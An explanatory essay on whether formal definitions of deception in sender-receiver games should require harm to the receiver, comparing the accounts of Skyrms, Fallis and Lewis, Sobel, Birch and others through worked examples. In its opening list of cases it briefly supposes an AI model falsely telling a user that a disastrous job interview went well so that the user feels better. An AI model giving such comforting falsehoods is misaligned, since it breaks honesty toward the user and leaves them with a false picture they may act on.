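# Deception that benefits the deceived, and whether a definition of deception should require harm

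## What a harm clause says and why these cases challenge it

On the traditional philosophical account, deception means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. This definition applies whether that person ends up better or worse off. Biologists, economists and philosophers who study signalling have since written more formal definitions, and several of these contain a harm clause, which counts a signal as deceptive only if it leaves the receiver worse off. The clause fits textbook examples such as female fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, which imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come to them. It fits much less well when the misled party seems to benefit.

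In an example from *Altruistic Deception* (Birch 2019), a student asks whether her essay is the worst in the class, and her tutor says it isn't, although it is. A doctor gives a patient an inert pill as if it were medicine, and the patient's pain eases. A caretaker who smells gas sets off the fire alarm because everyone in the building knows what to do when it rings. A user tells an AI assistant about a disastrous job interview, the assistant replies that it sounds as though it went well, and the user sleeps that night. All of these people end up with less accurate beliefs but are apparently better off. If deception requires harm, nobody has deceived them, which seems an odd conclusion, at least about the patient.

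### The sender-receiver game

Most of the formal definitions rest on a model that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. It has two players, a sender and a receiver. The world is in one of several states, and only the sender can see which. The sender sends a signal, and the receiver sees it and chooses an act. The state and the act together determine each player's payoff, which might be money or, for animals, reproductive success. In the simplest version, sending a signal does not itself reduce the sender's payoff.

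Signals have no meaning in advance. A signal's meaning depends on the sender's strategy, which is a rule for which signal to send in each state. If the sender uses signal M1 in states S1 and S2 but never in S3, a receiver who gets M1 can infer that the state is S1 or S2. A strategy can also be mixed, so that the sender sometimes uses one signal and sometimes another in the same state. The receiver's strategy is a rule for which act to choose in response to each signal. The information a signal carries is the difference between each state's probability before the signal and its probability given the signal. Neither the sender nor the receiver needs a mind. Bacteria send signals too, and the probabilities are those of the states from the receiver's position, whether or not the receiver has beliefs.

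### Skyrms's definition and its baseline

The most influential definition of deception within this model is in the philosopher Brian Skyrms's book *Signals* (2010). Skyrms says a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the state in which the sender sends it or raises the probability of some other state. He defines deception as misinformation that is "sent systematically" and "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver".

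Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, give the definition in symbols. They measure the information that a signal M carries about a state q as I(M,q) = log₂(P(q|M)/P(q)), which is zero if the signal leaves the probability of q alone, positive if it raises it and negative if it lowers it. Let q be the actual state, R(M) the receiver's response to M, and BR(q) the act the receiver would choose if he knew that the state was q. Then a systematic use of M in q is deceptive if and only if:

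- I(M,q) < 0, or I(M,q′) > 0 for some state q′ that is not the actual one;
- the sender's payoff from R(M) in q is higher than the sender's payoff from BR(q) in q;
- the receiver's payoff from R(M) in q is lower than the receiver's payoff from BR(q) in q.

The last line is the harm clause, and the line above it is the sender-benefit condition. Both compare what each party got with what they would have got under BR(q), that is, if the receiver had known the true state. Skyrms does not state this baseline when he gives the definition, but he uses it to work out his examples.

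One of those examples, a game with three states, reappears throughout the debate. *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by Fallis and Lewis (Peter Lewis, not David), describes it as a game in which the females of some simple species send signals to the males. Terrestrial females can mate on dry land or on the beach, Amphibious females on the beach or in the water, and Purely Aquatic females only in the water. The three types are equally common, and the male picks the place. In each cell, the sender's payoff comes first.

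| | A1: dry land | A2: water | A3: beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| S2: Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| S3: Purely Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Males and Purely Aquatic females have no conflict. The other two types of female do far better on the beach, scoring 10 there against 2 in the water. Males slightly prefer land with one of these types and water with the other, scoring 10 against 8. Without a signal, a male does best by always choosing the water, for an average of 6.7.

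Now suppose Terrestrial and Amphibious females both send M1, and Purely Aquatic females send M2. A male who gets M1 can rule out S3, and S1 and S2 each have probability 1/2. His average payoff would be 5 on dry land or in the water, but he is certain to get 8 at the beach, so he goes there.

When the female is Amphibious, M1 raises the probability of a false state, S1, from 1/3 to 1/2, so it carries misinformation in Skyrms's sense. If the male had known her type, he would have gone to the water, and she would have got 2 and he would have got 10. Instead, she gets 10 and he gets 8. The signal therefore meets every condition, including the harm clause.

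Not everyone accepts that verdict. The male is worse off only than a male who knows everything. Over many encounters he averages 8.7, well above the 6.7 he would get with no signal. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao 2017) takes the absence of signalling as its baseline and describes the same case as strategic withholding of information, not deception. Fallis and Lewis also reject the verdict, because M1 eliminates a false possibility and so, in their view, does not mislead.

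They do accept a variant in which Terrestrial females send M1 seven times in nine and M2 otherwise, Amphibious females do the reverse, and Purely Aquatic females send a third signal. M1 now mostly indicates S1, and when an Amphibious female sends it, the probability of the true state falls from 1/3 to 2/9. The male still goes to the beach, but only narrowly, since his expected payoff is 8 there and about 7.8 on dry land. As before, she gets 10 instead of 2 and he gets 8 instead of 10. It is hard to deny that this signal misleads, and it also meets the harm clause.

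Against the full-information baseline, the receiver in such a game can lose or break even but never gain, because BR(q) is by definition the act that gives him the highest payoff in the true state. So if the tutor's student and the doctor's patient really are better off misled than informed, the comparison must leave out something about their situation. Perhaps they would not have used the truth well, or perhaps their beliefs matter to them apart from what they do about them.

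### Why payoffs come into it at all

Some definitions of deception refer to who profits, and not only to truth and belief, because intention can't always separate deceiving from being wrong. Intention is the usual dividing line, but fireflies have no intentions of the required kind. Artiga and Paternotte point out that a definition that requires intentions leaves out many animals, while one that merely drops the requirement no longer separates deception from error.

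In Fallis and Lewis's example, subordinate tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give a predator alarm call when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys and leaves the callers with more of the food. A capuchin can also give the call because it has mistaken something harmless for a predator, and the call may sound the same and have the same effect on the monkeys who hear it. But the call at the feeding place benefits the caller, so selection or learning can maintain it. To distinguish such signals from accidents, Fallis and Lewis require that the sender benefit. They add that the receiver's loss doesn't explain why the sender sends the signal, which is one of their reasons for leaving out the harm clause.

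Payoff conditions also have to exclude signals that are honest but ambiguous, which is a more basic problem. If a signal means no more than how it changes the receiver's probabilities, it is hard to see how it could be false. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post on the problem, gives the example of a speaker who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times in five and at a tree the fifth time. A child listening might conclude that the word covers dogs and occasionally trees, or that the speaker lies a fifth of the time, and the pattern of use alone does not show which is right.

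Skyrms's notion of misinformation doesn't help with ambiguity, because any signal that rules out some states and leaves two or more open raises the probability of a state that isn't the actual one. Birch's main worry is the information bottleneck, a shortage of signals that forces a sender to use one signal for several states. Shea and colleagues work through a case with three equally likely states, two signals, and identical payoffs for sender and receiver. The sender uses M1 for both S1 and S2, and the receiver responds with A1, which gives each of them a payoff of 7 in S1 and 4 in S2. If the receiver knew the state was S2, he would choose A2 and each would get 6. With only two signals, the pair cannot do better overall.

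Neither the sender nor the receiver is exploiting the other here. Yet M1 in S2 carries misinformation and leaves the receiver 2 worse off than full information would, so the signal meets the harm clause. It does not count as deception because the sender is also 2 worse off, so the sender-benefit condition is not met. With Skyrms's baseline, then, the harm clause does not keep a helpful sender who has too few signals from being classed as deceptive.

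Some definitions depend on the harm clause. The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper (2003) start from a signal that animals give in more than one circumstance and that always produces the same response, which usually benefits receivers. Deception occurs if, in some other circumstance, that response benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. Birch points out that without the words "at the receiver's expense", any mutually useful signal that covers two states of the world would count as deceptive. He thinks the clause is popular because biologists would rather not say that a bird call has false content, and a condition on what a signal does to the receiver is the natural substitute for a condition on what it means.

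Payoff conditions may not exclude cooperative signalling. In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez treats sender and receiver as jointly managing a communication channel, and argues that arrangements that respect the interests of both equally can still count as deceptive under Skyrms's definition.

### Which definitions include the clause

*Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (McWhirter 2016) keeps both of Skyrms's payoff conditions but replaces misinformation with misuse, in which one type of sender uses a signal differently from the average sender, whose habits the receiver relies on. Shea and colleagues require false content as well as a benefit to the sender and harm to the receiver. The biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki (2005) do not require harm. They require only that the receiver respond in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if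 the signal meant something that is in fact untrue.

The economist Joel Sobel goes further and leaves payoffs out of the definition. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) calls a message deceptive if some other message available to the sender would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. He uses a separate term, damage, for a message that leaves the receiver with a lower payoff than another message would have. He can therefore say that deception sometimes benefits the receiver, as it perhaps does when a doctor refuses to reveal the details of a terminal diagnosis. He contrasts his definition with the guidelines of the US Federal Trade Commission, under which a practice is deceptive only if it has a material impact on the consumer. Sobel thinks this requirement is sensible for an agency whose purpose is to protect consumers.

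| Definition | What makes the signal misleading | Sender must benefit? | Harm clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynard Smith and Harper | It gets its usual response in the wrong circumstance | Yes | Yes |
| Skyrms | It moves a probability the wrong way | Yes | Yes, though he allows a weak form without it |
| McWhirter | This type of sender uses it differently from the average sender | Yes | Yes |
| Shea and colleagues | It has false content | Yes | Yes |
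| Searcy and Nowicki | The response suits a state of affairs that does not hold | Yes | No |
| Fallis and Lewis | It makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate | Yes | No |
| Artiga and Paternotte | Its function is to cause a misinformed state | No | No |
| Birch | It draws out an act whose benefits lie in another state | No | No |
| Sobel | Another message would have left beliefs nearer the truth | No | No |

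The sender-benefit column also matters for the tutor. A definition without a harm clause allows cooperative deception, in which the receiver gains. Altruistic deception, in which the sender also loses something, seems impossible if the sender has to benefit. Fallis and Lewis avoid this problem by counting benefits to the sender's genes, so an animal that loses something by misleading its kin for their own good can still qualify.

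Skyrms wrote that one could argue over the clause about the receiver, but "I do not think that much hangs on the choice." He suggested speaking of strong deception where the receiver loses and weak deception where that condition is missing. Birch notes that the weak kind would be very broad, since it includes every ambiguous signal from which a sender systematically benefits. In a model of animal signals, the choice may indeed be mostly a matter of naming, since the payoffs stay the same either way. It matters more in the doctor's case, because saying that a doctor deceived a patient is an accusation, and a harm clause would let the doctor answer it by pointing out that the patient feels better.

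### Three claims that cannot all be true

Applied to the essay, the pill, the fire alarm and the interview, the clause produces a plain inconsistency between three claims:

- These cases are deception.
- Deception requires harm to the receiver.
- The receivers in these cases come to no harm.

Each has something going for it, and any two of them rule out the one that remains.

Fallis and Lewis drop the harm clause, which says that deception requires harm, partly because of white lies. Artiga and Paternotte drop it because human lies can benefit or harm the liar and the listener in any combination. Birch drops it too, but he gives ordinary intuitions about white lies little weight. He worries that a definition with the clause would steer biologists away from looking for signals that mislead receivers and also help them.

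Someone who keeps the harm clause as part of a technical definition can accept that the student and the patient benefited, and deny that they were deceived in the technical sense. This is less of a problem than it may seem, because biologists already use "altruism" for the behaviour of ants without supposing that ants are concerned for one another. "Deception" could likewise have a technical meaning that differs from its everyday one.

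The other way to resolve the inconsistency is to keep both the harm clause and the everyday verdict that these cases are deception, and argue that the receivers are harmed. The student escapes embarrassment but loses a warning that might have led her to rewrite the essay. The patient has less pain but also less say over her own treatment. Whether such losses satisfy a harm clause depends on whether "worse off" means worse off overall or in one respect, a distinction the formal definitions can't express because they give each party a single number for each outcome. Whether comforting falsehoods generally leave the people who receive them worse off overall is also a factual question, and if they do, the inconsistency disappears without changing the definition.

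## How a misled receiver can end up better off

The student, the patient and the others seem to come to no harm, yet by Skyrms's baseline a misled receiver can at best tie with a fully informed one. If U(q,a) is his payoff from doing a when the state is q, R(M) his response to the signal M and BR(q) his best act in q, then

U(q,R(M)) ≤ U(q,BR(q))

in every state, and therefore on average too, however the sender arranges her signals.

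Ties are easy to find. Artiga and Paternotte mention insects that look like twigs. A predator that passes one over has made a mistake, but the mistake costs it nothing if other prey is abundant and just as nutritious. A real gain takes more. The inequality depends on four assumptions, and a falsehood that helps has to break at least one of them:

- The receiver's alternative to the misleading signal is the truth.
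- He would respond to the truth with the act that pays him most.
- His payoff depends on the state and the act, and not on what he believes.
- The payoffs that measure his gain are the ones that guide his choice.

### Compared with silence

Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the receiver's payoffs are as follows.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| S2 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
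| S3 | -9 | -6 | 5 |

With no signal, the receiver's average payoff is 2.3 from A1, 1.3 from A2 and 3.3 from A3, so he plays A3. A3 never gives him a high payoff, but the other two acts give him poor payoffs in S3.

Now suppose the sender always uses M1 in S1 and uses it a third of the time in S2. She uses M2 the rest of the time in S2, and M3 in S3. This strategy is only an assumption. The example leaves out her payoffs, so it gives no reason to think that she would stick to it or that the pair are at an equilibrium. A receiver who knows her strategy and gets M1 assigns probability 3/4 to S1, 1/4 to S2 and 0 to S3. A1 then gives him an average payoff of 9, against 2.5 for A2 and 2.75 for A3, so he plays A1.

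When the sender sends M1 in S2, the probability of the true state drops from 1/3 to 1/4 and that of a false one more than doubles. The receiver plays A1 and gets 6. Had he known the truth, he would have played A2 and got 10. After silence, he would have played A3 and got 2. The message therefore leaves him 4 worse off than if he had known the truth, but 4 better off than if the sender had stayed silent.

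The receiver gains because M1 correctly rules out S3. The signal's false lean towards S1 doesn't add to the gain, but it isn't strong enough to cancel it. If M1 had meant "S1 or S2" with even odds, A1 would have averaged 8 and he would still have played it. One signal can inform the receiver about one thing and mislead him about another, and comparing his payoff with what he would get without a signal combines the two effects.

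The example needs its third state. With just two, a misleading signal can only move probability from the true state to the false one. If that makes the receiver switch acts, the new act must be better than the old one in the false state. It can't also be better in the true state, or he would have preferred it from the start. So in a two-state game, a misleading signal never leaves a receiver who responds optimally better off than no signal would. Sobel proves a more general version of this result.

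Silence could also mean either that nobody signals at all, which is the baseline that Shea and colleagues use, or that this sender keeps quiet on this occasion. A student who asks her tutor whether her essay is the worst and gets no reply has learned something. Sobel's model can include a message that stands for silence, but he points out that receivers will not in general leave their beliefs unchanged when they get it. The tutor may therefore be choosing between telling the truth, saying something false, and staying silent in a way that reveals the truth.

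The no-signalling baseline also affects what a signal means. According to Birch, Shea and colleagues define a signal's content as the set of states in which sending it leaves both parties above the baseline. If the sender also gained from A1 in S2, and the pair were at an equilibrium, M1 would mean "S1 or S2". It would then be true in S2, so the receiver's gain would no longer come from a falsehood.

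The receiver's benefit can also be judged either on one occasion or over the whole arrangement. Over many rounds of the example, he averages 7.9, against 8.3 with the truth every time and 3.3 with no signals, so he would prefer the arrangement to no communication. Martínez argues that sender and receiver care about the whole code, meaning both strategies together. He applies this to the game of the Terrestrial, Amphibious and Purely Aquatic females. The females' best code gives them an average of 10 and the males 8.7. The males' best code gives them 10 and the females 4.7. Exactly halfway between the two codes, the females average 7.3 and the males 9.3.

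One way to reach that midpoint uses a signal that Terrestrial females send seven times in ten and Amphibious females three times in ten. When an Amphibious female sends it, the probability of her true type falls from 1/3 to 3/10, and the male goes to the beach and gets 8 instead of 10. She has deceived him by Skyrms's conditions, including the harm clause, even though the code is an even compromise between the sexes. Martínez concedes that no equilibrium of the game reaches this compromise, so the code shows what a fair pair could agree on, not what evolution would produce.

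Outside worked examples, we often have to guess how the receiver would have fared without the deception. Artiga and Paternotte discuss a chimpanzee called Yeroen, described by the primatologist Frans de Waal. Yeroen hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking again, Nikkie may have lost an easy rise in dominance, or he may have lost nothing. Nobody knows which, but most people would call the limp deceptive anyway.

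### When the receiver would misuse the truth

Artiga and Paternotte define the full-information baseline as the highest payoff the receiver could get in the actual state. Fallis and Lewis describe it as how well he would have done had he known the state for certain. The two baselines differ if he would not have chosen the best action even with that knowledge.

Suppose in the example the receiver panics on learning that the state is S2 and falls back on A3. He gets 2 if he is told the truth and 6 if he receives M1. On the second reading he has gained 4 by being misled, while on the first he has still lost 4, because he could have chosen A2. The caretaker's fire alarm is a similar case, because the people in the building know what to do about a fire but might do something foolish about gas, such as switching on a light to look for the leak.

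In all signalling, the sender knows something about the state that the receiver doesn't. Birch thinks that cooperative deception in animals also requires the sender to respond to that state as if she knew better than the receiver what is good for him. In evolutionary terms, past encounters with this state must have shaped her behaviour but not his. Birch can imagine this happening between adults and their young but finds it hard to imagine elsewhere, and he suggests this is one reason why examples are so scarce.

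Artiga and Paternotte found no real examples, so they invented hypothetical ones. In one, a few members of a species become able to detect an elusive predator and warn the others with an existing alarm call for a different predator. The others flee in a way suited to the wrong predator, but this is still the best response available to them. In another, a tiny organism gets eaten by cows by moving dead ants to where cows will swallow them, and then helps the cows' digestion. In both cases, the misled animals do only as well as they would if they knew the truth and responded in the best way, since well-informed animals would have fled in the same way and a well-informed cow would have eaten the ant. They gain from being misled only if they would in fact have responded worse to the truth, as they probably would.

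Among people, a gain of this kind also requires that the sender be limited in the messages she can send. "There is a gas leak, so walk out now and don't touch the switches" would serve the residents at least as well as the alarm, if the caretaker could get it to everyone in time. If the sender can add an instruction to the fact, she doesn't have to choose between a falsehood and a bare fact that the receiver will mishandle. Some such falsehoods are therefore necessary only because the sender is in a hurry or can't make herself understood.

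### When the belief itself pays

The inequality assumes that a belief affects the receiver only through her actions. That is wrong for the student, because learning that her essay is the worst also hurts. Suppose the truth would lead her to rewrite it, which would make her 3 better off, while the hurt would make her 5 worse off. She is 2 better off with the tutor's falsehood, even though she would have responded to the truth perfectly.

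If the deadline has passed and she can't rewrite anything, she can't act on the truth, so even a slight hurt from hearing it leaves her worse off than the falsehood would. This is probably why discussions of kind falsehoods so often use the example of incurable illness, where the patient may seem unable to do anything with the information. But people who know they are dying often can use it, for example to settle their affairs or refuse further treatment.

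The doctor's inert pill breaks the same assumption in a different way. If the patient's pain eases because he expects it to, the benefit comes directly from the belief. His only act is swallowing the pill. Knowing the truth wouldn't ease his pain in the same way, however well he used it, unless a pill he knew to be inert also worked.

### When the sender counts different payoffs

A receiver may also respond to the truth as he wants to, while the sender thinks he wants the wrong things. Suppose that in S2 he would choose A2, which is worth 10 to him, over A1, which is worth 6. The sender is thinking of his health and scores A2 at 3 and A1 at 6. If she misleads him into choosing A1, he is 3 better off by her scores and 4 worse off by his own.

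Sobel allows for self-deception by treating the receiver as a future version of the sender, and suggests that the incentive to deceive arises when the two versions have different preferences. For example, someone who sets the bedroom clock ten minutes fast is trying to mislead a later self who will care too much about staying in bed. There is a similar gap in animals, which act on hunger or fear, while biologists measure the payoff in reproductive success. Acting on hunger or fear usually serves reproduction, but it doesn't have to.

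A deceiver who decides what counts as a gain can easily claim that the receiver gained. Such a gain is weaker evidence that the receiver was not harmed than relief from pain is, because a patient in pain would judge the outcome the same way as the doctor.

### Luck

False signals sometimes help by accident. If a monkey mistakes a shadow for an eagle and gives the alarm, the others might leave the branch just ahead of a snake that none of them had noticed. They would be better off than if they had known only that there was no eagle, but no better off than if they had also known about the snake, because then they would have moved anyway.

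Nobody calls it deception when a receiver is misled by accident and benefits, and definitions exclude such cases without considering the receiver's payoff. Skyrms requires the sender to send the signal systematically, Birch requires the signal to belong to a strategy that selection has maintained, and Fallis and Lewis require that the receiver not be misled by accident.

Fallis and Lewis show that comparing the sender's payoff with what she would get under full truth is a poor test of whether a misleading signal is accidental. In one state of a game they describe, the sender gets 0 if the receiver knows the truth, 4 if a misleading signal leads him to A1, and 12 if an uninformative signal leads him to A3. The misleading signal gives the sender more than the truth would and the receiver less (0 instead of 10), so it meets all of Skyrms's conditions. But the sender had a better option that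 misled nobody. Her signals in that state have an average payoff of 4.5, and in the standard model of selection a signal with a below-average payoff becomes rarer. Her use of the misleading signal might just be a mistake that selection is removing.

### Lying, deception and damage

Sobel's way of dealing with all this is to define three things separately and then prove when one brings another with it.

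A message is a lie if its accepted meaning, such as "the state is S1 or S2", is false. How the hearer interprets it doesn't matter, so a seller's inflated claims are lies even if every buyer discounts them correctly and ends up with accurate beliefs.

Deception concerns beliefs. A message m is deceptive in state q if the sender could have sent another message n that would have left q possible, and the receiver's beliefs after m are a mixture of the beliefs after n and beliefs that assign q zero probability. In symbols, μ(·|m) = p·μ(·|n) + (1−p)·ρ, where ρ(q) = 0 and p < 1. Equivalently, compared with n, m lowers the odds of the true state against at least one other state and raises them against none.

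For damage, the comparison with another available message is between the receiver's payoffs in q, not his beliefs.

In the example, M1 in S2 is deceptive because M2 would have made the receiver certain of S2, and damaging because he would then have got 10 instead of 6. Compared only with silence, M1 is not deceptive, because it lowers the odds of S2 against S1 but raises them against S3, and it is not damaging, because the receiver gets 6 instead of 2. Whether a message is deceptive or damaging in Sobel's scheme therefore depends on what else the sender could have sent.

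In "Lying and Deception in Games", Joel Sobel considers using the receiver's prior beliefs as the baseline for judging deception, but rejects it. With that baseline, a message could count as deceptive even if it didn't change the receiver's beliefs, and some senders outside equilibrium couldn't avoid deceiving. Under his own definitions, the sender always has a message that doesn't deceive and one that doesn't damage, and a receiver who ignores her can't be deceived or damaged. He also wants partial disclosure to count as deceptive when full disclosure is possible, even though it leaves the receiver with more accurate beliefs than the prior.

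A message can damage the receiver without deceiving him. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an act equal to the state, and an adviser who knows the state wants the act to be 0.1 higher. In the most informative equilibrium, she sends "low" for states below 0.3 and "high" for the rest, and he responds with 0.15 or 0.65. If the state is 0.32, she sends "high" and he overshoots by 0.33, when "low" would have left him only 0.17 short. The message damages him, but it isn't a lie, and it isn't deceptive either, because after "low" he would have ruled out the true state. He knows this will happen now and then, but his average squared error is 0.03 with her advice and 0.08 without it. Sobel concludes from games of this type that receivers can benefit from an arrangement that allows damaging messages.

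### When deception must do damage

Sobel's first result covers receivers with state-specific preferences, for whom only one act has a positive payoff in each state, and that act differs from state to state. A deceptive message never gives such a receiver a higher payoff than the message that would have led him to assign a higher probability to the true state. He gets a positive payoff only by choosing the act that matches the true state, and if he would choose that act when he thinks the state is unlikely, he would also choose it when he thinks it is more likely. The deceptive message may not leave him worse off, though, because he could choose the wrong act after either message.

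A decent second-best act is enough to make the assumption fail. In the example's table, A1 has a payoff of 6 in S2. Suppose a message moves the receiver from 1/3 on each state to 2/3 on S1 and 1/6 on each of the others, while silence would have left his beliefs unchanged. The message lowers the odds on S2 against S1 and leaves them unchanged against S3, so in S2 it is deceptive compared with silence. It also makes A1 his best act, with an average payoff of about 6.2 against 3.2 for A3, and he gets 6 instead of 2. The false confidence helps him because it leads him to risk an act that happens to suit the true state fairly well.

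Sobel needs a narrower kind of deception to get a result for receivers with any payoffs. A message is strongly deceptive if some other message would have led the receiver to put more probability on the true state and reduce the probability of every other state in the same proportion. It is influentially deceptive if, in addition, no act is best after both messages. An influentially deceptive message always damages a receiver who responds optimally, whatever his payoffs. The proof uses the lemma behind the two-state argument above, that a receiver's payoff in the true state never falls as his beliefs move towards the truth in this way. Conversely, only influentially deceptive messages do damage under every possible set of payoffs.

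With three or more states, two sets of beliefs rarely line up like this, except when one of them is certainty of the truth, which lies at the end of every such line. So if the sender has a message that would reveal the state and be believed, any less informative message that changes the receiver's act is influentially deceptive and harms the receiver. This is the same limit on gains as before, but the comparison is now with a message the sender could actually have sent rather than an ideal standard. The tutor and the doctor both have such a message, so neither can defend the falsehood as a clever choice of signal. They would have to argue that the student or the patient doesn't fit the model.

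Sobel proves that in common-interest games, where sender and receiver get the same payoff from every combination of state and act, no message at an equilibrium is damaging. If another message would have given the receiver a higher payoff, it would have given the sender a higher payoff too, and she would have sent it. Deception can still occur at equilibrium, but it doesn't leave the receiver worse off than another available message would have.

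The reasoning depends only on the sender's choice, not on the receiver's competence. It therefore still holds for a receiver who would misuse the truth, provided that the sender knows how he will react and chooses the best message for him. The result about influential deception assumes that the receiver responds optimally. In the fire alarm case he does not, but he and the sender still have a common interest, so the alarm can be strongly deceptive and do no damage. An information bottleneck is consistent with both optimal response and common interest. The receiver does worse than he would with the full truth, but a well-meaning sender has nothing better to send, so by Sobel's definition she has done no damage.

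The painful diagnosis is harder to fit into Sobel's model. One of the two reasons Sobel gives why a sender might deceive a receiver for the receiver's benefit is to protect him from painful information, as when a doctor hides a terminal diagnosis from a patient. But in the model the receiver's payoff depends on the state and on what the two parties do, not on the message or the beliefs it produces, so it doesn't include the pain of hearing the news. If beliefs did enter the payoff, the lemma would fail, because the patient's payoff could drop as he came closer to the truth. All the results about when deception must do damage would then be unsettled for the cases that make people doubt the harm clause.

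His other reason is paternalism, where the sender deceives the receiver to stop him from doing something self-destructive. It is unclear from the remark whether the receiver would be making a mistake by his own standards or acting on preferences that the sender rejects. If the receiver would be making a mistake, the case resembles the fire alarm, and the false message may be the best one available to him. If he simply wants something else, the two no longer have a common interest, and a sender who could have told him the truth has damaged him, judged by the receiver's own payoffs.

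## Definitions that drop the clause: accuracy and function

If a receiver can gain from a misleading signal, a definition that requires him to lose will miss some deception. Deleting the harm clause would avoid this, but in several definitions the clause also helps to keep honest, ambiguous signals from counting as deceptive. A definition without it needs another way to exclude those signals, and still has to separate deception from error.

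The biologists Searcy and Nowicki left the harm clause out of their 2005 definition. They require that the response benefit the sender and that it would be appropriate if the signal meant something untrue. The capuchin's alarm call at the feeding place meets both conditions. Running for cover is the right response to a predator, but there is no predator, and the caller is left with the food. The call counts as deception whether or not the monkeys that ran lost anything.

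Birch thinks the condition about appropriateness is too broad. Fleeing in response to an alarm call would also be appropriate if the call meant that a vehicle full of poachers was coming, so a call that benefits the caller would count as deceptive whenever no poachers were nearby, even with a leopard in plain view. The definition has to refer to what the call actually means, and Searcy and Nowicki give no method for determining that.

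### Measuring accuracy

Fallis and Lewis define deception using probabilities instead of meanings. On their definition, a signal is deceptive if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate and the sender benefits from sending it. They present this as a looser version of the traditional account, on which a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief. They replace false belief with less accurate probabilities because a big bet in poker can deceive an opponent who merely becomes doubtful enough to fold. They also use benefit to the sender, instead of intention, to distinguish deception from accident.

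The Brier rule is a common measure of accuracy. It gives the actual state a value of 1 and every other state a value of 0, then adds up the squared differences between the states' probabilities and these values. A score of 0 is perfect, and higher scores are worse. In the game of the Terrestrial, Amphibious and Purely Aquatic females, the scores when the female is Amphibious (S2) are as follows.

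| What the male has to go on | Probabilities of S1, S2, S3 | Brier score if S2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 |
| M1, when all Terrestrial and Amphibious females send it | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.50 |
| M1, when Terrestrial females send it 7 times in 9 and Amphibious females 2 times in 9 | 7/9, 2/9, 0 | 1.21 |

In Skyrms's sense, M1 carries misinformation in both lower rows. By the Brier rule, it misleads only in the last row. Fallis and Lewis compare the middle row to a street performer's game in which a ball is under one of three cups. A player who turns over the third cup and finds it empty gives each of the others a probability of 1/2. The probability of one wrong cup has gone up, but the player has learned something.

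Skyrms's measure also has an odd consequence, as Fallis and Lewis point out. Suppose S1 is true, and a signal raises the probabilities of S1 and S2 from 1/3 to 2/5 each, which leaves 1/5 for S3. The measure counts this signal as misinformation because it makes S2, which is false, more probable. A second signal that restores the starting probabilities also counts as misinformation, because it makes S3 more probable. By the Brier rule, the first signal improves the score from 0.67 to 0.56, and the second returns it to 0.67.

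Accuracy can therefore serve one of the harm clause's purposes. When a well-meaning sender has too few signals and uses M1 for both S1 and S2, the receiver's beliefs move to (1/2, 1/2, 0), which is more accurate than where he started. The signal doesn't mislead him, and we can establish this without knowing who gained or lost.

Fallis and Lewis don't commit to the Brier rule or any other measure. They argue that the signal in the last row misleads on every measure epistemologists have proposed. Probabilities of (2/3, 1/3, 0) would be better than (7/9, 2/9, 0), since they raise the probability of the truth without raising that of any falsehood. And (2/3, 1/3, 0) is no better than an even spread, which also gives the truth 1/3 but splits the rest between the two falsehoods.

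The choice of measure matters more when the states are not equally likely at the start. Suppose their probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the true state is S2, and a signal rules out S3. The probabilities become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The truth has become more probable, yet the Brier score worsens from 1.04 to 1.13. The logarithmic rule depends only on the probability of the true state, so under that rule the same change is an improvement. Fallis and Lewis had argued against the Brier rule in a 2016 article, and they need something closer to the logarithmic rule if accuracy is to exclude every honest but ambiguous signal from the definition of deception.

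Martínez's objection to Skyrms's definition, that it can count a cooperative code as deceptive, also applies to the accuracy definition. He checked his even compromise between the sexes against the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scoring rules, and under all three, the signal that Amphibious females send three times in ten makes the male's probabilities less accurate.

### Two arguments against the clause

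Fallis and Lewis give two reasons for leaving the receiver's loss out of the definition of deception, and credit both to Fallis's 2015 article on Skyrms. First, requiring a loss rules out altruistic deception, although people often deceive others to benefit them, for instance with white lies that spare them embarrassment or upsetting news. Second, and more important in their view, the receiver's loss does nothing to explain why the sender sends a misleading signal.

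The second argument concerns the purpose of the payoff conditions. They grant that a definition should ideally say what something is without explaining why it happens, but argue that deceptive signals differ from merely misleading ones in that something explains why senders send them. The sender's gain can supply that explanation. The receiver's loss normally can't, since the capuchin gets its food whether the monkeys that ran away went hungry or had already eaten enough. Between direct rivals, the receiver's loss can be the sender's gain, but then it already counts as a benefit to the sender.

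This is a good reason not to use the harm clause to separate deception from accident. It does not apply to the clause's other use, in a definition like Maynard Smith and Harper's, which is to exclude useful signals that cover more than one state. Fallis and Lewis rely on their account of accuracy to exclude those signals.

The argument from white lies raises a difficulty for their own sender-benefit condition. A parent that misleads its young at a cost to itself can still meet the condition, because benefits to the sender's genes count. If the young survive and carry the genes behind the signal, selection will maintain the signal. Birch warns that it is hard to add up these benefits in signalling games without counting some of them twice.

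But the tutor is not related to his student. Fallis and Lewis concede in a footnote that their framework may not capture people who deceive without benefiting, but reply that people usually do benefit from misleading others. The tutor, for example, avoids an awkward conversation. However, receivers are usually harmed, and Fallis and Lewis did not accept that as a reason to keep the harm clause.

They also measure the sender's benefit differently from Skyrms, who compares it with what she would get if the receiver knew the true state. Suppose each of three states has its own best act, worth 10 to each party, but there are only two signals. The sender uses M1 for S1 and M2 for the other two states, and the receiver answers M2 with the act that suits S3. In S2, that act gives each of them 2. If she sends M1 in S2 instead, he chooses the act for S1, and she gets 5 while he gets nothing.

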